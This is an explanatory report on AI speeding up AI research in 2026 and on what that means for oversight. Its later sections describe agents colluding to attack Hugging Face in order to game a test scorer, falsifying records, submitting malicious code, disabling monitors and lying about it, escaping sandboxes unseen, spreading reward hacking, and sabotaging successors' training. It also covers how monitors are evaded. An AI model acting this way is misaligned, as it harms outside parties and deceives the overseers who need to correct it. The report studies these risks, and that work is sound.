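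Research companies see a similar gap. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons on real work are far shorter than METR's trend implies. He estimates that the trend's horizon at an 80% success rate is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because he converts general test scores into time horizons and the tasks differ. But shorter horizons on real work are consistent with METR's own finding that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

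### The choice of research direction

Choices of research direction lack the quick, checkable feedback that programming and mathematics offer. A choice may take months to prove right or wrong, and even then luck can make a poor one look good. AI systems therefore get less useful training on these choices, and evaluators have fewer ways to score them.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These findings are consistent if a design can be technically acceptable but not worth using. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

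Anthropic has tested Claude models on a smaller decision, what to do next in a research session. It selected 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when the researcher had gone off course. The models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It rated Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

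Models are therefore improving at choosing a next step, but the test favours them. Anthropic selected moments when the human choice had gone badly, so a win rate above 50% does not mean that the models have better judgement than people in general. The judge was also a Claude model, which may prefer the kind of suggestion that Claude makes. In every case, a person had already decided that the investigation was worth starting.

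The main objection from the 25 interviewed researchers, that AI may struggle to recognise valuable ideas, remains largely untested. Evaluators could test it by giving AI systems and human teams equal compute, letting each choose its own projects, and asking experts months later which results had mattered, without telling them which came from AI. Such a trial would be expensive, and so slow that, at the current pace of AI development, the models would be out of date before the experts could answer.

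## Measurements from inside AI companies

Tests on set tasks cannot show how much AI speeds up a company's own research. Anthropic and OpenAI published internal figures on this in 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks studying data from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's staff guess that AI makes them about 12 times faster, while METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. These figures could both be roughly right, because the first is about how fast staff work and the second is about how fast the models improve.

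### Four quantities

| Quantity | What it measures | Figure for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Code volume | How much code each engineer adds to the company's codebase | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 |
| Staff productivity | How much more people get done than they would without AI | 4 times in March 2026 and 12 times in October, by their own estimates |
| Share of work automated | How much of the research AI leads or does alone | Claude led 26% in August 2026, up from 1% in March |
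| Pace of capability progress | How fast each new model improves on earlier ones | About twice the earlier pace in October 2026, by METR's estimate |

Code, productivity and automation measure the work that goes into AI research, while the pace of capability progress measures the result. The first three can rise a lot while the pace rises only a little. An intelligence explosion would be a change in the pace, which is the hardest of the four to measure.

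### Code volume

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared codebase. Its share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026, when Claude began to work alone for longer. This timing is good evidence that AI caused the increase. Anthropic says it does not reward engineers for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code.

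Claude's true share of the code is probably above 80%. If each engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. People probably don't write more code by hand than they did then, and one employee reported writing no code at all for about five months. The other 20% includes files generated by other software and some of Claude's work that the company's tracking misses.

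Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. One reason is that people take on less valuable work when code takes less effort to produce. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so the estimate does not measure time saved.

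Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines of code a day and now merges 800, but each of the extra 700 lines is worth a fifth as much as an old one. The day's work is then worth 100 + 140 = 240 of the old lines. Code volume has risen eightfold, while useful output has risen 2.4-fold.

Anthropic says human review of the extra code has become a bottleneck, and it now also has Claude read every proposed change. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website.

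### Staff productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. This excludes jobs like the 800 fixes and makes the answer more informative than a count of lines of code.

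The estimate is still a guess about a situation the respondents had not been in for some time. People can be badly wrong about this, as the developers in METR's early 2025 trial were. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

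Respondents may also have understood the question differently. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines a fourfold gain strictly. Under this definition, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and giving them up in exchange for technical staff who worked four times faster at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were this useful.

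By October, the self-estimate had risen to 12-fold. It came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, where employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The 12 is also an average, whereas the 4 in March was a median, so the two polls do not show that productivity tripled in seven months. A few very high answers can raise an average a lot. If nine people answered 5 and one answered 75, the average would be 12 and the median 5.

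### Share of work automated

Anthropic rated its own research on Epoch AI's scale, and the share that Claude leads under human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. This 26-fold rise can mean a modest rise in productivity. For example, a project might once have taken people 100 hours. If Claude now leads 26 hours' worth of it, and people spend a tenth of that time on instructions and approval, they still work 74 + 2.6 = 76.6 hours and finish about 1.3 times as fast. Claude also helps with the other 74 hours, so the real gain should be larger, but the share alone isn't enough to calculate how much larger.

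*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is as easy to automate as the work Claude has already taken over. Companies tend to automate the easiest tasks first, so the last quarter of the work may take much longer to automate than the first.

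Anthropic also tracks how often Claude finishes a job without correction. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model classifies each session as successful or not, and the mix of tasks changes as staff learn what to delegate.

Anthropic has checked one of its Claude judges for bias. In the test of research judgement described earlier, a judge preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's at 64% of 129 moments when the researcher had gone off course. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it does not simply favour Claude. The 64% figure also depends heavily on which moments were chosen. If strong and weak moments were equally common, Claude's suggestion would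 be better about 42% of the time, and a researcher who always followed it would usually do worse.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had met its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't specify a minimum success rate, so a system could meet it and still fail often. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

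Use of agents has grown fast. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they ran for less time in total than people worked. But running time measures effort, not results, so an agent that runs all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that runs all night and solves the problem.

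OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six categories of work. Output in every category grew between January and August, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. But OpenAI counted tokens, and a decision takes far fewer tokens to write than a program, so planning would make up a small share of the count even if agents did a lot of it.

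Some of the best evidence is that OpenAI's researchers now ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team ended its sessions. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which the questions moved. Unlike poll results, these changes do not depend on anyone's opinion of AI. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of compute had grown too, so AI may not account for all of the increase.

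OpenAI measures success with an AI classifier that estimates how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it. The company leaves out cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

According to OpenAI's follow-up report in November, the unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

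To see what such rates could mean for a researcher, suppose a task takes three hours by hand, while giving it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task. With a success rate of s, the expected time is 0.5 + 3 × (1 − s) hours.

| Success rate | Expected human time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 2.8 hours | 1.07 times |
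| 46% (October) | 2.1 hours | 1.4 times |
| 25% (code that serves models) | 2.75 hours | 1.09 times |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |

Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% turns a negligible speedup into a useful one, but the researcher is still far from twice as fast. The calculation leaves out partial successes, which save some time, and work the researcher does while the agent is running. It also leaves out undetected errors, which waste time later.

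### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Neither company's productivity or automation figures show how fast its models are improving. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's news report *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

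*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the data included test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa explains that this let METR place models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

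METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on test results. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
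| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic made almost two years' worth of progress in one year, 1.9 times the earlier pace. If the pace had been only 1.1 times the earlier one, it would have made about 13 months' worth, which few people would call a dramatic change.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the scale itself. Such an index has no natural unit, so METR had to assume how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed. If the hardest tasks are much harder than the rest, recent gains count for more. Brinsa reports that different assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

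METR offers two explanations for why the result is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, which could make the comparison with their models misleading.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of its staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks. Progress on these tasks, which have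 clear answers, may not carry over to open-ended research.

### A jump or a faster trend

A single unusually good model could make progress look faster without any lasting change. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone fit this explanation, with one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The explanation is less plausible when unreleased models are included, because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9 times, from about 1.7 times in an earlier Anthropic document.

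The data could also reflect both a jump and a steeper trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's public graph without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that the remaining points fitted quite well with a jump at Mythos, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This would still be a lasting acceleration, but a smaller one. The graph has few points, so it is easy to draw several plausible lines through them.

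### The causes of the acceleration

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level. METR calls this estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

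METR had Anthropic's internal figures on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration in progress. Larger training runs produce better models, but Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025. Continued growth at the same rate would only have kept progress on its old trend, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had grown faster than before.

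After METR's assessment appeared, the commentator nostalgebraist suggested in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that a new training method might be another explanation. OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through problems in steps. Nobody credited coding agents, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024 but did so similarly in late 2025. It may have adopted the same kind of training on a large scale a year later.

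METR partly agrees, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but its claim about AI concerns October 2026. Both can be true only if the original causes faded while help from AI grew enough to replace them. That is plausible, because gains from a new method usually shrink as researchers use up its easiest applications. But the index cannot show whether the cause changed, because the trend stayed equally steep throughout and would look the same either way. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for believing that the cause changed. Cotra took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

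### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra points out that if AI has doubled the pace of capability progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms, and researchers mainly affect the algorithms. If each source used to contribute the equivalent of two doublings of compute a year, doubling the pace means going from four doublings a year to eight. If training compute still contributes two, algorithms must contribute six, three times as many as before. If training compute had contributed half as much as algorithms, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast.

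Researchers also need chips for experiments, so speeding up their work does not speed up algorithmic progress by the same factor. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experimental compute matter equally. Algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra roughly estimates that AI must now be multiplying researchers' labour about tenfold.

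The same reasoning in reverse shows that large productivity gains lead to smaller gains in capability progress. The table is based on the productivity figures above and on the assumption that training compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. It leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

| Gain in labour | Gain in algorithmic progress | Gain in the pace of capability progress |
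|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times (the example of eight times as much code) | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's March poll) | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times (Anthropic's October polls) | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

An eightfold rise in code could therefore accompany only a 30% faster pace. Cotra observes that the tenfold estimate is close to the 12-fold gain staff report. This agreement is weak support for either number, since the staff figure comes from an emoji poll and the tenfold estimate from a model with guessed weights.

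The required gain in labour also depends on how much compute Anthropic has put into experiments. METR's confident conclusion concerns training compute, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research compute matters too. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to give them more chips so that their ideas do not have to wait. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

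software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stayed the same, labour would have to rise 7.4-fold to triple software progress. If compute rose in step with labour, a threefold rise in both would be enough. Tadepalli calculates that with this growth in compute, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused the purchase. A regulator might still care about the difference between extra chips and faster researchers, because it could restrict research compute without restricting how staff use AI. Outsiders can't settle the size of the effect without knowing how fast Anthropic's research compute has grown.

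### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, including evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, but it could not remove the conclusion. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and could disclose when a finding depended on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

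Despite the redactions, anyone can check the rough trend by comparing scores for public models. But outsiders can't check most of the evidence that AI caused the acceleration, so they have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. The redacted material might not persuade every reader either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

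Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, Mowshowitz notes. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The evidence behind that judgment could help settle the economists' dispute over scarce compute.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's wish not to help other developers move faster is reasonable, since a description of what sped up its research could guide them. Withholding these details also benefits the company commercially, and outside readers can't tell whether a particular redaction prevents a dangerous leak or protects a commercial advantage.

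The public summary of Anthropic's August risk report left out how close the company thought it was to doubling the pace of its research. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it had become less confident of this because its task-based tests were too easy to register further gains. The private version put the central estimate just below two. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.2. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety framework treats a doubling of the pace, if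 AI is plausibly the cause, as a capability threshold.

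## Incidents and studies that bear on human oversight

If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast, its staff have half as long to find faults in each model before the next equally large advance. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and elsewhere bypassed the controls meant to catch such faults, and sometimes switched them off. People can still investigate these incidents, but they increasingly need other AI systems to do so.

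### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them began to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents broke in to obtain private information.

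OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, study the incident on its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that the agents' main goal was to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. One agent sent others hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments to gather information for the group, even though this could have made them fail.

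Agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they reached their answers. About 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated contained false entries, all small in scale.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), OpenAI did not notice the attack for several days, and by then Hugging Face had reported it to the FBI. The institute's newsletter says the agents were trying to steal answers, but Wijk and colleagues are a better source on the motive because they had the agents' written reasoning.

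The incident shows that a narrow aim, in this case passing a test, can lead agents to carry out a serious attack on an outside company. It also shows that developers cannot assume each agent will act alone. Researchers told Axios that better security controls would not be enough to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

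The investigation had limits. Because the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also admit that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions.

In the same month, a model from another company, Anthropic's Mythos 5, overstepped its limits during tests of its hacking skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran the tests with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI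 cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

### Agents that weakened their monitors

Both July incidents happened during hacking tests, which encourage aggressive behaviour, but the cases OpenAI described on 20 October happened during ordinary coding work inside the company. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. It had instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it may have treated the alerts as such messages. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

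OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off, and said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents may have followed instructions too zealously or had some tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might fix overzealousness but would do little about a tendency to evade. The false denial is worrying either way, because a programmer who asks an agent what it has changed needs an honest answer.

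### METR's Frontier Risk Report

Two months before the Hugging Face attack, METR warned that agents inside AI companies might act without permission. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how staff used the models. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), it was plausible that agents inside these companies could launch a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents operates without people knowing or approving, and that they had a motive to do so.

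However, METR judged that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant size from a company that was actively investigating, or keep one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Agents were good at engineering tasks with results that are easy to check, but much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

"Motive" also has a narrow meaning here. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

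The Hugging Face attack fits this account of motive. But METR's reassurance that agents have limited ability to hide applies only once a company is investigating, and OpenAI was not investigating when hundreds of its agents began to cooperate. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

To test Anthropic's defences against a misaligned AI system, a METR researcher worked inside the company and played the part of one. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. AI models at the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to evade the monitors in the same way. That conclusion holds only while models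 need to write out their reasoning.

### Monitors and written reasoning

Monitors like OpenAI's read an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. AISI defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might degrade. By December the institute had test results, which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. They found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

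One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take about six minutes. Models have also become better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

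AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, restricted environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the better measure of how well the model could escape if it tried, but it applies to a pre-release version with safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

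OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that ordinary progress causes part of the decline in monitorability. It found that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make them better at controlling what they write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. A company could not fully prevent this by avoiding one bad training method.

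Monitoring is still useful, and AISI thinks it works best when misconduct is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. In the cases where OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their records or weaken monitoring, their reasoning remained transparent. But models may behave differently when they suspect someone is watching, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well in use. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI also found that agents wrote much less reasoning when told about a monitor.

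### How much people still read

The decline matters more because people now see very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) compiles the companies' figures for Apollo Research, a group that studies deception and loss of control. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of those, which is one in every one to two million of all transcripts. OpenAI's monitors sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions for review.

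Reading so few transcripts could be enough if the monitors select the right ones, but people cannot easily check whether they do. If the monitors missed serious misconduct in one transcript in 10,000, Anthropic would have 5,000 to 10,000 such cases a week, yet a random sample of 50 transcripts would have only about a 0.5% chance of including one.

Companies also have a reason to involve people less. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. As agents get faster, each pause for a person holds up more research.

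### Cheating that spreads among agents

A monitor that catches misconduct may still fail to contain it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating, but an honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

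| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing; it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, then a new problem | 70% |
| An empty record on an earlier problem, then a new problem | 32% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw its decisions still cheated. Even when a cheat is rejected, other agents can see code that passes the test. An accepted cheat also seems to act as permission, and agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for cheating. A company that finds a cheat may therefore need to remove it from the shared record as well as reject it.

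Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating on the first problem reached 30% after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but stayed at 12% when they posted warnings. Warnings worked less well once the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 82% of agents cheated after a warning in that situation, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

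Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so cheating does not always spread. Most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and all used programming problems with a faulty test. They show how readily cheating can spread, but they do not measure how often a first cheat appears in a real company.

### How a flaw could pass to the next model

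Vaid's agents influenced one another through shared text, and their underlying models did not change. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record, so the cheating mostly did not carry over beyond the original conversation. To last, a flaw would have to enter the next model's training.

AI agents could accidentally teach new models to cheat. Agents already generate and filter the data used to train these models, and help provide the scores they learn from. If an agent wrote a practice problem with a faulty test, and training rewarded answers that passed, the next model would learn to cheat. Vaid cites earlier research in which cheating learned in training spread to unrelated tasks.

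A misaligned agent could also deliberately tamper with its successor's training, then sabotage the safety tests to hide it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle" when it repeats, with each successor more capable than the last and so better at hiding the same changes. The evidence is much stronger for some steps of the cycle than for others.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agents break rules and conceal it | Observed in tests and inside companies |
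| Agents help to train and test new models | Observed; companies report it |
| A misaligned model passes standard alignment tests | Observed with models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned |
| An agent deliberately gives a successor its own aims | Inferred from the access that agents have |
| The flaw grows worse over several generations | Inferred from the previous steps |

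Testing every generation of AI systems would help, but a test that misses a flaw once will probably miss it again. The chance of a flaw going undetected through three generations is therefore probably higher than the one in eight expected if each test had an independent 50% chance of catching it. AI agents also increasingly help to write the tests.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs, and that METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. At a company that trains new models quickly, the system under investigation might help build its successor before the investigation ends.

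### Whether safety research can keep pace

The same automation could produce better monitors, tests and training methods. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, thought this had a real chance of working. He separates empirical research, which tests ideas by experiment, from conceptual research, such as judging an argument about how a much more capable system would behave. People can check experiments much as they check other science, but conceptual work is much harder to evaluate because even experts disagree about what a good answer looks like.

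Later results fit this distinction. Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on a supervision problem with a clear score, but in METR's November tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Automated safety research is likely to advance fastest where a program can measure success, which is not possible for some of the hardest safety questions.

This could make safety research fall behind work on making models more capable, even if AI is equally good at both. Suppose a safety project and a capability project each take ten weeks, including human checking, and AI then does everything except the checking ten times faster. If the safety result takes people two weeks to check, that project now takes 2.8 weeks. If the capability result takes only half a week to check, because a test score provides most of the evidence needed, that project takes about 1.5 weeks.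 The gap would narrow if people learned to check safety work faster, or if the capability project had to wait for chips.

Carlsmith also considers the danger that AI systems doing the research might secretly sabotage it. A misaligned system could withhold its best ideas or produce results that look sound but are not. Pistillo and colleagues add that an agent with authority over research priorities could spend the safety budget on useless experiments or favour model designs that are harder to monitor. Such choices would be hard to detect because an honest researcher could make them by mistake.

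There is some evidence of progress on safety. The difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and the other models in Vaid's experiments may partly reflect better alignment training. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) observes that models may be getting safer even as they get harder to monitor. But if monitoring weakens, people will find it harder to tell whether a model has become safer or has only learned to look safe. Company leaders acknowledge that nobody has solved alignment and monitoring well enough, yet their companies expect that between 2027 and 2028 AI agents will be able to develop their own successors without people.

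On present evidence, safety research lags behind capabilities research. It does not have to advance as fast if companies wait for its results before they train or deploy the next model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at the frontier developers still make those decisions, and decision-making is the part of AI research that companies have automated least.

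## Company thresholds and voluntary delays

Frontier developers decide for themselves whether to delay a model until safety research catches up. They set the rules for this in their safety frameworks, and those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each include a capability threshold for automated AI research. Each company judges whether it has crossed its own threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI have also weakened their commitments to delay models if competitors do not delay theirs.

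### The three thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold that can be crossed in two ways. The first is if the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", in which AI progress runs at twice its normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

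Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would therefore bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three model generations, whichever is faster.

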